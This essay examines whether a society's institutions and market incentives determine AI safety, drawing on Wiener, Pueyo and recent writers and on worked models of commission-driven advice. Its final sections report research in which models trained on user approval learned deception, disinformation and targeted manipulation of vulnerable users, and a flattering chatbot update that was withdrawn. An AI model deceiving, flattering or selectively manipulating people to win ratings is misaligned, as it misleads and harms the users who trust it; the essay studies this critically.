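# Does a society's structure decide whether powerful AI can be deployed safely? The argument and the evidence from past technologies

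## What does it mean to say that a society decides whether a technology is safe?

In much of the work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, engineers try to stop systems from failing, and governments and companies try to keep them out of the hands of criminals. Some writers think this work misses the main problem. They argue that powerful AI cannot be safe in a society that revolves around selling and consumption, or in one where a few people hold most of the power, because whoever controls the AI will use it to manipulate everyone else. On this view, making the AI more reliable would only help them do so.

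Some of their opponents think that certain technologies are dangerous in any society. Others think that rivalry between states matters more than how any one state runs its domestic affairs. Still others point out that markets often make products safer, because firms that hurt their customers tend to lose them.

A society's institutions are its lasting rules and organisations, such as property law, regulators, elections, unions, and the ownership of newspapers and broadcasters. Its social structure is those institutions together with its distribution of wealth and power. Consumer-oriented values are the priority a society gives to buying, selling and rising consumption over other aims. These values can differ between societies with similar structures, and a country with strict regulators may still give consumption a high priority.

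Safety is a matter of degree, because almost every widely used technology does some harm. How safe a technology is depends on how much harm it does, to whom, and over how long.

### Accident, misuse and structural harm

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a failure of the technology or its operators. For example, a self-driving car might misread the road and hit someone. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation causes on purpose, as when a scammer sends an employee a deepfake (a realistic synthetic recording) of her boss asking for a bank transfer.

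AI policy researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two headings miss a great deal because both tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from the incentives many actors face, without any of them intending it or making a mistake. One of their AI examples comes from nuclear deterrence. A state that can hide its missiles and submarines can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deters enemies from attacking. If AI made those weapons much easier to find, each side would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost them. The resulting war might involve no AI, and nobody would have misused a system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

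One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the danger. Replacing the swindler with an honest person, or a careless engineer with a careful one, would remove much of the danger, but replacing one general in the nuclear crisis would leave it about the same.

Real events can be harder to classify. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident, but market and career incentives had made it more likely. If institutions can make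 accidents more likely in this way, then accidents are partly a social matter.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It usually counts as an accident, though an unusual one, because the system may pursue those aims very competently.

### Manipulation and persuasion

The writers who blame society mostly fear manipulation, which is easy to confuse with persuasion. Persuading people means giving them reasons they can weigh, while manipulating them means changing what they believe or do by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. A chatbot that tells a smoker what cigarettes do to the lungs, names the studies and answers his objections is persuading him. If a company that sells an AI companion finds from the chat logs that one customer is loneliest after midnight, and has the companion plead with her at that hour to buy an upgrade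 so that they need not part, it is manipulating her. Whether an attempt is persuasion or manipulation doesn't depend on how often it works.

Manipulation can fall under any of the harms above. A government that orders a manipulation campaign is misusing AI. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval may unintentionally produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. If every firm in a market flatters its customers because any firm that stopped would lose them, the harm is structural.

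### Does technology go its own way?

How much a society can do about any of this depends on how far it controls technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, a volume of essays by historians, Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill gives you one with industrial capitalists.

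The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, split technological determinism into a theory of society (new technology causes social change) and a theory of technology (technology changes by itself, from outside society). They find a partial truth in the theory of society. The historian Lynn White, for instance, traced feudalism among the Franks to the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider strike with a spear at full force without falling off, but an army of such riders needs so many horses and so much armour and training that a society has to reorganise itself to support it. MacKenzie and Wajcman call this story a parable because the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so something else about the Franks must have mattered too.

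MacKenzie and Wajcman do keep a softer version of the claim. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies fit some social arrangements better than others, and that relying on plutonium for power would push states towards more surveillance to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that the modest recycling of spent fuel by the time they wrote had not restricted civil liberties. They still think the form of the argument deserves attention, because a society that adopts a technology may be opting for more than it can see.

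They reject the theory of technology outright in favour of social shaping, the view that social groups and institutions decide what a technology becomes and does. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compared electricity supply in London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single cheap system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, some 70 small generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might make toast, light the office and read at home with three different kinds of electricity. British physics and British engineers were as good as any other country's. Hughes argued that the cause was political. Since 1882 Parliament had passed a series of laws that protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties, and no local government could regulate a network that ran beyond its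 own boundaries. This slowed London's industrial development, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his 1983 book.

Hughes did not think society stays in control for ever, though. As a system grows, factories tool up for it, engineers build careers on it, banks invest in it, and agencies and universities organise themselves around it, all of which makes it hard to change. Hughes called this "technological momentum". The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blogger's review of the 1994 essays, describes his position as a compromise in which social shaping best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones. So a technology is easier to steer when it is young, but that is also when people know least about its effects.

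Momentum doesn't make a system's future inevitable either. Hughes thought it took something like a war to break momentum. In *Reconfiguration, contestation, and decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) add social and regulatory movements, and they count American electric streetcars and British coal among the mature systems that declined anyway.

Public talk about AI mostly treats it as a force acting on society from outside. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) complains that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI does this. Its main example is the senator Bernie Sanders, who in October 2025 warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Yet Sanders also proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich to fund health care for all. He seems to treat AI's arrival as inevitable,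 but the harm it does as something policy can limit. These are separate questions, and the dispute over AI and social structure is mainly about the harm.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that society decides whether AI is safe can mean at least three things, and a writer can easily defend one and then conclude another.

In its strongest form, the claim is that society alone determines whether a technology is safe. Even very powerful AI would be safe in a good society, and it would be unsafe in a bad one however well engineers built it. Both halves are universal claims, so a single counterexample could refute either. A grave AI disaster in a well-run and fairly equal country would refute the first, and a consumer society that deployed powerful AI with little harm would refute the second. Past technologies can only make either half more or less plausible, by analogy. A defender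 would have to show that wherever institutions are good, there is very little harm of any kind, including harm from misalignment, and such evidence would be hard to get. A defender could also decide after each disaster that the society must not have been a good one, but this would make the claim true by definition and therefore useless.

A more modest claim is that society affects how much harm a given AI does. To support it, we need evidence that harm rose more in one society than in another when both used the same technology, and some reason to attribute the difference to their institutions.

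The weakest claim is that society is one factor among several, alongside the design of the machine, the skill of its operators and rivalry between states (the subject of a theory by Dafoe). Almost nobody denies this. It can be true even where the more modest claim is false. Suppose an unequal country already has more fraud than an equal one, and AI adds a thousand frauds a year to each. Social structure then affects the total amount of fraud but not the amount AI adds. The weakest claim is useful only with estimates of how much harm a change of institutions would prevent and how much a change of machine would. Making those estimates requires cases where only the technology changed and cases where only the institutions did.

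### A test, and what can spoil it

Historical evidence can most directly test the claim that society changes the harm a technology does. Suppose an index of some harm is 5 in society A and 20 in society B. After a new technology arrives in both, the index rises to 7 in A and 30 in B.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Society B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Gap between B and A | 15 | 23 | 8 |

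After the technology came, B was worse than A by 23. It was already worse by 15 beforehand, and the technology cannot have caused that part of the gap. The technology's effect was 2 in A and 10 in B, and institutions may account for the difference of 8, not the whole gap of 23. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it also works for radio, looms or cars.

The word "may" is needed because the calculation assumes that, without the technology, harm would have changed by the same amount in both societies, which nobody can observe. Suppose a recession hit B in the same years and would have added 6 by itself. Then the technology added only 4 in B, and the difference between the societies shrinks from 8 to 2. The assumption is more plausible if harm had risen and fallen together in the two societies for years beforehand. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, a historical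 situation in which similar people were exposed to different conditions for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. For example, a hill might block a broadcast signal from one town but not from the next.

Uptake can differ too. Suppose a tenth of the people in A and half of the people in B use the technology, and harm rises by the same amount per user in both. Harm then rises more across B's population only because more people there use the technology. But if they took it up because firms advertised it heavily, B's institutions are still partly responsible for the larger rise. A comparison should therefore report the rise both per user and per person in the whole population.

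It is also tempting to pick cases because they fit the argument. The stirrup and the London power stations are good stories partly because they show such sharp contrasts. One such case is enough to refute the idea that a technology has the same effects everywhere, but these cases can't show how often institutions make a large difference. The outcome in London was also expensive electricity, which is quite different from the harms people fear from AI. Researchers can avoid this selection problem by choosing which pairs to compare before looking at the harm, and by keeping the pairs that don't support the argument.

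Even a clear difference in technology between two places need not come from their institutions. Hughes retells the story of Robert Fulton, who tried to run the kind of boат he had built for the Hudson on the Mississippi. He lost out to local builders, whose broad, shallow boats with light high-pressure engines could cope with sandbars and muddy water. The difference in design came from the rivers rather than from institutions. Whole societies differ in many such ways, so it is usually better to compare something smaller, such as two broadcasting systems or two liability laws.

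The comparison also depends on whether we measure the increase in harm in absolute or proportional terms. The technology added five times as much harm in B as in A, but the proportional increases were similar, at 50 per cent in B and 40 per cent in A. If new technologies tend to multiply whatever harm a society already has, B's main problem is its initial harm level of 20.

A last difficulty is that an index counts only harm that has already happened, so it is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A technology with a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe each year will most likely look harmless in both societies for decades, whatever their institutions. The measured difference between them will be nearly zero until a catastrophe happens.

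## Who has argued that AI cannot be safe in the society we have, and on what grounds?

The argument is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he predicted that computers would run factories without workers. He thought such machines would amount to slave labour, and that anyone competing with slave labour had to accept its terms. A man with a pick already could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to do the same to people who make routine decisions, until the average person had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He called for a society based on "human values other than buying or selling".

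He didn't think scientists could stop the technology. If the responsible ones gave it up, he wrote, the most irresponsible and venal engineers would develop it instead. So he treated the arrival of the machines as more or less inevitable and argued that their effects would depend on how people organised society.

### Wiener on manipulation

Later in the same book, Wiener argues that the evidence is against a belief held by many Americans, that free competition corrects itself as a body keeps its temperature steady. In game theory, a contest among many clever and ruthless players usually leads to unstable alliances and betrayal. Real markets also contain plenty of people who are neither clever nor ruthless, and the knaves find it more profitable to exploit these "fools" than to fight each other. They use one set of lies to get the fool to buy a brand of cigarettes and another to get him to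 vote for a candidate. They learn which lies work from radio ratings and opinion polls, and they can always hire statisticians and sociologists.

Wiener thought people are fairly sensible about what they see for themselves, and that neighbours in a small town can drive out a swindler by making his life unpleasant. In a large society, the rich can hide behind privacy, libel law and their ownership of the press. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important of these protections. He argued that profitable media drive out unprofitable ones, that the wealthy few who own them spread the opinions of their class, and that they attract people who want power. His explanation therefore combines selling with unequal ownership, and either could exist without the other.

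He gives examples for all this but no measurements. In the same book he warns that social statistics cover too short a period, under conditions that change too much, to support firm conclusions. This warning applies to his own account of the press.

In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for the general public, Wiener also complained that Americans value information, like everything else, by what it will fetch on the open market. He declined to say whether this was immoral, but he objected that information makes a bad commodity. Gold keeps its value as it changes hands, and two bars are worth twice as much as one, but a second copy of a piece of news adds nothing, and the news itself soon goes stale. People who treat information as property therefore tend to hoard it when they should be using it. During the war, three secret projects each needed to solve the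 same kind of equation, and they lost at least six months because none could learn from the others. This is a good argument against hoarding, but it doesn't show that selling information makes people easier to deceive.

The other argument bears more directly on AI. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect data on production, markets and average human psychology, and work out the government's best move. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation. But people would react to what the machine did and so spoil its predictions. Dubarle thought the predictions could be stable only if the public was ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or willing to leave decisions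 to a privileged few.

Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to take over by itself. The danger he saw was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He believed a version of this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where officials made policy by a mechanical technique, so his criticism extended beyond consumer society. Adamson writes in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* that he avoided political labels and described his thesis as "neither pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity".

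Wiener also worried about the machines themselves. He compared a machine that learns to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made. This is an early description of misalignment, which a better society wouldn't obviously fix. By 1954 he had become a little more hopeful, after two meetings where many business managers seemed aware of the social dangers of automation. But if managers' good intentions can make a difference, society's structure doesn't fully determine the outcome.

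### Pueyo's thought experiment

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that good intentions would make very little difference. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people in pursuing virtually any goal. Most writers on it ask how engineers could make it pursue the goals they intend. Pueyo assumes that engineers have already done this, and that technology has advanced about as far as it can. He then asks what would happen in a neoliberal economy, where governments see their main job as supporting markets and otherwise avoid intervening.

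In such an economy, he argues, the firms that grow fastest gradually take over, whatever their managers would prefer, by a process much like natural selection. Growth depends heavily on retained earnings, the part of its earnings that a firm keeps. For all firms together, Pueyo writes these as:

RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the output that firms produce from natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. Firms subtract from this the wages they pay (w for each unit of labour), the dividends and interest they pay to households (i for each unit of capital), the wear on their equipment (δ) and net taxes (g). Workers live on the wages, owners live on the dividends and interest, and the taxes fund public services. A firm that cuts any of these costs has more left to grow with.

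Labour might fall to zero as machines replace workers, but Pueyo thinks it might also survive, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need minerals that are running out. Workers who kept their jobs would gain little, because firms influence what people want, and AI makes them better at it. Pueyo points to targeted advertising, machines that imitate emotional relationships, and evidence that advertising leads people to work longer for lower wages so that they can buy more. Firms can also get workers to identify with the firm. In the extreme case, people would become addicted to both consumption and work, and their wages would be just high enough to keep them alive and working.

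Owners would lose out too, because a firm that pays dividends keeps less than a rival that pays none. Firms with no effective owners, or owned by other firms, would outgrow it, and i would also fall to zero. (Pueyo admits that advertising pushes the other way, by giving shareholders a reason to want cash.) Shareholders would also lose their economic function, because software can decide where to invest. When he wrote, automated systems already determined at least half of American share trading. Equipment would last longer, except where competition forced firms to replace it quickly. Governments would serve the market, partly through surveillance and coercion, and would negotiate with firms for enough tax to keep doing so. Firms would get more out of each unit of natural resources, but they would use the savings to expand, so they would still do enormous environmental damage.

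With wages at a minimum and no dividends, households would buy very little, and nearly all demand would come from firms investing in their own growth. The economy would be highly efficient but would benefit no one, not even the senior managers and shareholders who might have expected to gain the most.

Solving the technical alignment problem doesn't prevent this, because the harmful goals come from competition. If a firm's AI loyally serves its owners, the firm falls behind competitors whose AIs work to grow the business instead.

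Pueyo puts no numbers into the equation, so the result depends on his assumptions. He assumes, for example, that selection among firms is strong enough to override everything else, but mergers, lobbying and bailouts can keep a slow-growing firm alive for a long time.

Pueyo's argument also requires that something people depend on stays scarce. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other pays dividends and grows by 7 per cent. After fifty years the second firm's share of their combined size has fallen from a half to a fifth, but the firm is nearly thirty times larger than when it began, and its shareholders are much richer. The first firm's faster growth harms them only if it makes the things they need more expensive. Pueyo argues that this could happen, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that even a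 tiny share of an astronomical output would be a fortune. Food could remain scarce while output soared, he says, and firms with other uses for the land could push food prices out of people's reach. He mentions the role of biofuels in recent famines.

The assumption I find hardest to accept about our society is that politics barely interferes. The result would not hold if a government could tax firms and pay every citizen an income. Pueyo gives three reasons to doubt that governments could do this. First, globalisation and dependence on computers make it increasingly hard to take power back from markets, especially as firms get better at shaping what people want. Second, rules about software are hard to write, and he quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who in 2015 knew of no large movement for regulating AI. That evidence is out of date, because the European Union has since passed an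 AI Act. Third, Pueyo says that people who lived off the profits of automated firms would be parasites, and that parasites in nature survive only by reproducing fast. But pensioners already live partly off firms they do not run, and they rely on courts and voters, rather than fast reproduction, to keep that income.

Manipulation matters mostly at this political step. Wages can fall to zero without it, because machines are cheaper than workers. But people who kept their judgement would presumably vote to stop this long before they were starving, so Pueyo has to explain why they wouldn't.

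### The recent versions

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview on 30 March 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." He said the same was true of most fears of technology, and asked how much anyone would fear a technology if the whole world were run like Denmark. Klein had asked him about superintelligent, self-replicating AI, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang had argued in the *New Yorker* that the case for runaway self-improvement looks less plausible the more closely one examines it.

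Chiang's remark is about why people fear AI, and their reasons may differ from the actual dangers. If self-improving AI proved possible, living in a country like Denmark wouldn't protect anyone from a system that a company had built elsewhere. His remark applies much better to fears about jobs, because a generous welfare state reduces what a worker has to lose.

Two years later, prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to accumulate wealth and power. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner. They added that the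 industry leaders who signed were best placed to accumulate power this way, and that the regulation those leaders wanted would entrench them further.

Lazar and colleagues mention power-hungry governments alongside unscrupulous corporations, so they do not blame capitalism in particular. They appeal to history but cite no historical cases. Much of their argument is about timing, because they thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Forecasts have since changed, and the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system went from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. A shorter wait weakens the case for giving rogue AI lower priority than rogue humans, though it doesn't make those humans any less dangerous.

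These dates come from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent statement of the argument. The paper builds on Pueyo and belongs to post-growth economics, a school that thinks the economy should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of growth in output. Its central claim is that an economy that is not aligned with human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI that is. Companies in an arms race compete for profit and speed, which conflict with safety. Markets also respond to what people want rather than what they need, and advertising strongly influences what they want.

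O'Neill and colleagues write that developing very capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. But a company's products do not automatically take on its aims. A profit-seeking firm will sell a cautious accounting program if accountants want one. The goals an AI learns depend on how its developers train it, and the developers' incentives affect that training only indirectly. The claim needs evidence that firms under commercial pressure train systems in harmful ways.

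In new data from O'Neill and colleagues on 417 occupations, the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, after large language models (the technology behind chatbots) arrived, this pattern weakens or even reverses, and the exposed jobs now include teaching and therapy. AI may therefore threaten work that people value. The data do not show whether a growth-oriented economy is to blame, because the researchers do not compare it with any other kind. They say the risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy, but no country has built powerful AI in one.

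*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay that appeared on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website in August 2026, quotes Chiang but tries to separate the two things he thought hard to distinguish. If an AI mixes up facts or falls for stupid tricks, the problem is technological. Whether the gains from AI are widely shared, and who pays for its energy, depend on incentives in a capitalist system. The same time-saving AI assistant could let doctors listen to their patients for longer, or let the managers of a practice give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four.

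The division is useful, but it fails for sycophancy, which the essay classes as technological. According to the essay, developers choose to train models that please users with flattery and a show of competence. If they do so because pleased users come back, the cause is commercial, even if the fix is a change in training. Of the faults the essay describes, sycophancy also comes closest to manipulation.

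The essay cites Apertus, a Swiss model, as a sign that other incentives are possible. Public institutions built it on public computers powered by hydropower, using data licensed for the purpose. Apertus shows that a public body can build a model without a profit motive, but showing that such models are safer would require comparing the harm they do with the harm commercial models do.

### The shared argument

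No one text contains the whole argument, but it can be put together from them roughly as follows.

1. Powerful AI will make whoever controls it much better at influencing what other people believe, want and do, and less dependent on their work.
2. In a consumer society with very unequal power, a small number of firms and governments will control it.
3. Competition for profit or power will push them to use it against other people's interests, and those who hold back will lose ground to those who don't.
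4. Voters, regulators and unions will not be able to stop them, partly because they will have lost bargaining power and partly because AI will have influenced their opinions too.
5. More reliable AI will serve its controllers better and will leave the previous three points as they were.
6. So powerful AI cannot be deployed safely in such a society.

The premises give a reason to expect a good deal of harm, but how much depends on how strong competition is and how much resistance remains. They would show that AI cannot be safe only if competition were extremely strong and resistance extremely weak, as in Pueyo's scenario. They also don't show that AI would be safe in a better society.

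The writers also disagree about the premises. Wiener thought the manipulators of his day were still far from perfect, so he would have expected the first premise to become true only later. The writers disagree most sharply about who ends up in control. Lazar and colleagues think people will, and that the harm will come from misuse. Pueyo thinks that eventually nobody will, because competition replaces managers and owners too, so the harm is structural and better managers wouldn't help. A law that takes AI away from a few reckless executives might therefore satisfy Lazar and colleagues, but it would be nearly useless if Pueyo is right.

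They also disagree about resistance and about the danger from AI itself. Pueyo warns of a point of no return that could come well before superintelligence. Lazar and colleagues think the future of AI is still within collective control, and Schneier wants to steer AI without slowing it down. O'Neill and colleagues consider misalignment a grave danger that the economy makes worse, while Chiang doubts that runaway AI is plausible.

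### Two objections

According to Pueyo, the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the opposite view, writing in 2005 that an open free-market system gives AI its best chance of being aligned with human interests. One reason to agree is that customers can stop using a product that harms them, while people usually can't escape a government that does.

Kurzweil's view holds best when customers can tell that something is wrong. Schneier's essay says the big developers have worked hard on visible faults, such as models losing track of context, but have given much less priority to reducing flattery and false confidence. A customer soon notices when an assistant gets the facts wrong, but she may never notice that it flatters her, and may like it better for doing so. If the essay is right, Kurzweil's view holds for much of what people mean by reliability but fails for the faults closest to manipulation.

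The other objection is that states without capitalism had the same drives. The Soviet Union abolished private industry and still built nuclear and biological weapons. A defender of the argument can reply that firms push harder, because a firm that automates keeps the profit and leaves the public to deal with the unemployment, while a government has to deal with both. That may be true of jobs, but it is less convincing for weapons and surveillance, which give the government itself more power. Wiener would probably have accepted the objection, since he thought Moscow had a governing machine of its own. He would not have thought it enough to end the rule of buying and selling if a small group of officials could still use the machines on everyone else.

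## Why would a consumer market turn AI to manipulation, and does it?

Economists usually take people's wants as given and judge a market by how well it satisfies them. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith objected that in a rich country producers create many of the wants they then satisfy, largely through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the dependence effect. If a company has to talk people into wanting something, their buying it is poor evidence that they are better off.

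Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this argument would apply equally to novels and symphonies. People learn to want those from the people who produce them too, and nobody thinks less of literature for it. Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from. But a seller can also create a want with a trick that the buyer later regrets falling for, and Hayek's reply doesn't address that case. The question for AI is when sellers have a reason to use such tricks.

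### Competition for people's weaknesses

The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller thought that sellers nearly always have a reason to manipulate buyers. Their book *Phishing for Phools* (2015) borrows the word "phishing" from internet fraud. According to Kling's sceptical review, *Phools and Their Money*, they use it to mean getting people to do things that benefit the "phisherman" rather than themselves. A "phool" is anyone who falls for this, and ProMarket notes that this includes Akerlof and Shiller. They admire free markets but think competition leads sellers to find people's weaknesses as reliably as their needs.

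Suppose a phone company's sales staff can talk customers into a bigger plan than they need. If the company refuses to do this, a rival will do it and use the extra money to undercut the company's prices. Decent managers then have to copy the rival or lose the business. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theory reply, argues that honesty sometimes gives a trader an advantage.

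Kling wrote that the book left him with more questions than answers. Its definition of a phool is so wide that it might include a man who knows exactly what cigarettes do to him and buys them anyway, although nobody bypassed his judgement. The book's thesis also leaves open when honest firms would win.

### Products that take a long time to disappoint

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad. The user eventually gets bad news about a bad product, but never about a good one. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults are hidden for a while. A mobile game, for example, may let players win easily at first and later charge them for extras. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average, or six months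 if ρ is 2 per year.

Before AI, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can work this out from the behaviour of similar users, and the user doesn't realise that it can.

Suppose a platform carries 100 products, of which 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. A user who picks at random has a 50 per cent chance of getting a good one. If the platform steers her away from the glossy products, her chance rises to 50 in 75, or 67 per cent. If it steers her towards them, her chance falls to zero, but she won't find out until the gloss wears off. Until then she sees no faults and becomes more confident. Once a bad product without gloss would have shown its faults, she will put the chance that hers is good at 67 per cent as well, and she will be willing to pay more for it.

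The same data can therefore help or harm her. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if gloss wears off quickly, the platform doesn't gain enough from exploiting it, so it guides users towards better products and both sides benefit. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform's profits still rise but users are worse off than before AI. Adding products then harms users further, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

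The model assumes that the platform identifies glossy products perfectly, though Acemoglu and colleagues say that their main results hold without this assumption. The assumption that users are naive matters much more. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any offer except the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform couldn't use its data at all. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary for general readers, treats users who soon correct their mistakes as equivalent to gloss that soon wears off. So the model predicts manipulation in any economy where a platform profits from what people buy and people learn slowly about the products, but it doesn't show how common such products are.

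### An assistant on commission

A simpler calculation shows what this means for a chatbot that gives advice. Suppose an assistant can recommend product A, which pays its owner a commission of 1, or product B, which is worse for the user but pays 3. With probability d, a user who gets the bad advice notices and leaves, which costs the owner 20 in future business. Recommending A earns 1, and recommending B earns 3 − 20d on average, so steering her to B pays if

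3 − 20d > 1

or in other words if d is below 10 per cent. An owner who cares only about profit will give good advice when d is 15 per cent and bad advice when it is 5 per cent.

| Situation | Steering pays if | Limit on d |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 − 20d > 1 | 10 per cent |
| Only half of users follow the advice | 2 − 20d > 1 | 5 per cent |
| A lost user costs only 8 | 3 − 8d > 1 | 25 per cent |
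| Subscription with no commissions | −20d > 0 | never pays |

The starting case assumes that users always do what the assistant recommends. If half of them buy A anyway, recommending B earns an average commission of only 2, and the limit on d falls to 5 per cent. A more persuasive assistant raises the limit back towards 10 per cent, and may also reduce d itself by describing B so well that fewer users suspect anything.

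An assistant that knows its users can earn even more. Suppose d is 4 per cent for half of them and 20 per cent for the other half. The average is 12 per cent, so steering everyone would lose money. But if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, it can steer the first group, earning 2.2 from each of them instead of 1, and give honest advice to the second group, who are more likely to complain but now have no reason to.

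Competition can discourage manipulation or encourage it. If users can easily switch to an honest rival, those who notice bad advice are more likely to leave, which raises d. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so the owner loses less when one leaves. Commissions can also pay for low prices. Suppose each recommendation costs 2 to produce. The honest assistant earns 1 and has to charge the user another 1 to break even. If d is 5 per cent, the assistant that steers earns 3 − 1 = 2, which covers its costs, so it can be free. Users who can't tell good advice from bad will choose the free one, as Akerlof and Shiller would expect.

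Subscriptions remove the reason to recommend B, as long as the assistant's owner doesn't also take commissions. But the owner still wants people to renew. Suppose users show the assistant business plans that are likely to fail. If honest criticism makes 6 per cent of them cancel and praise makes only 4 per cent cancel, praise keeps two more customers in every hundred. Praise loses more customers than it keeps only if more than two in a hundred later blame the assistant for their failed business and leave. Because the failure might take a year, and the user might well blame the economy or herself, praise is what Acemoglu and colleagues would call a very glossy product.

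Getting rid of advertising also has a downside. In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), advertising revenue helps pay for the quality of an AI service. Capping adverts reduces how much they spoil the service, but it gives the platform less reason to invest in quality, so users don't automatically gain.

### Training on what people like

In the commission example, an owner decides to steer people. But AI systems might learn to mislead people without anyone deciding they should, because developers train them on what sells. O'Neill and colleagues' claim that a growth economy will produce harmful AI depends partly on whether this happens.

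El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories. Another model simulated twenty people, who read the texts in pairs and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning texts and, in a second version, on the audience's reasons as well. They then used a separate model to check how often the texts misled people.

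According to the abstract, sales rose by 6.3 per cent while deceptive marketing rose by 14 per cent, and on social media a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The sales and deceptive marketing figures come from two different versions of the training. The increases are less dramatic in absolute terms. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, which is a large change, but Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

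Misleading people also didn't always help a model win. After the first kind of training, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43 per cent of its pitches, up from 0.91 per cent, but won almost exactly half of its contests against the untrained version. Still, harmful content became more common in nearly every comparison, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Training also made at least Llama's sales pitches more persuasive. When El and Zou showed people its product descriptions from before and after training, people preferred the later one in 520 of 925 cases. The experiment supports the claim that training for market success can make a model less honest, but the effect was mostly small, and a company could test for it before releasing a model.

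The problem would be harder to find if a model misbehaved with only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. These models acted much like the assistant that steers only the users who won't notice, but nobody had designed them to do so.

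Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering people and agreeing with almost anything they said. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Trials with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its own testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

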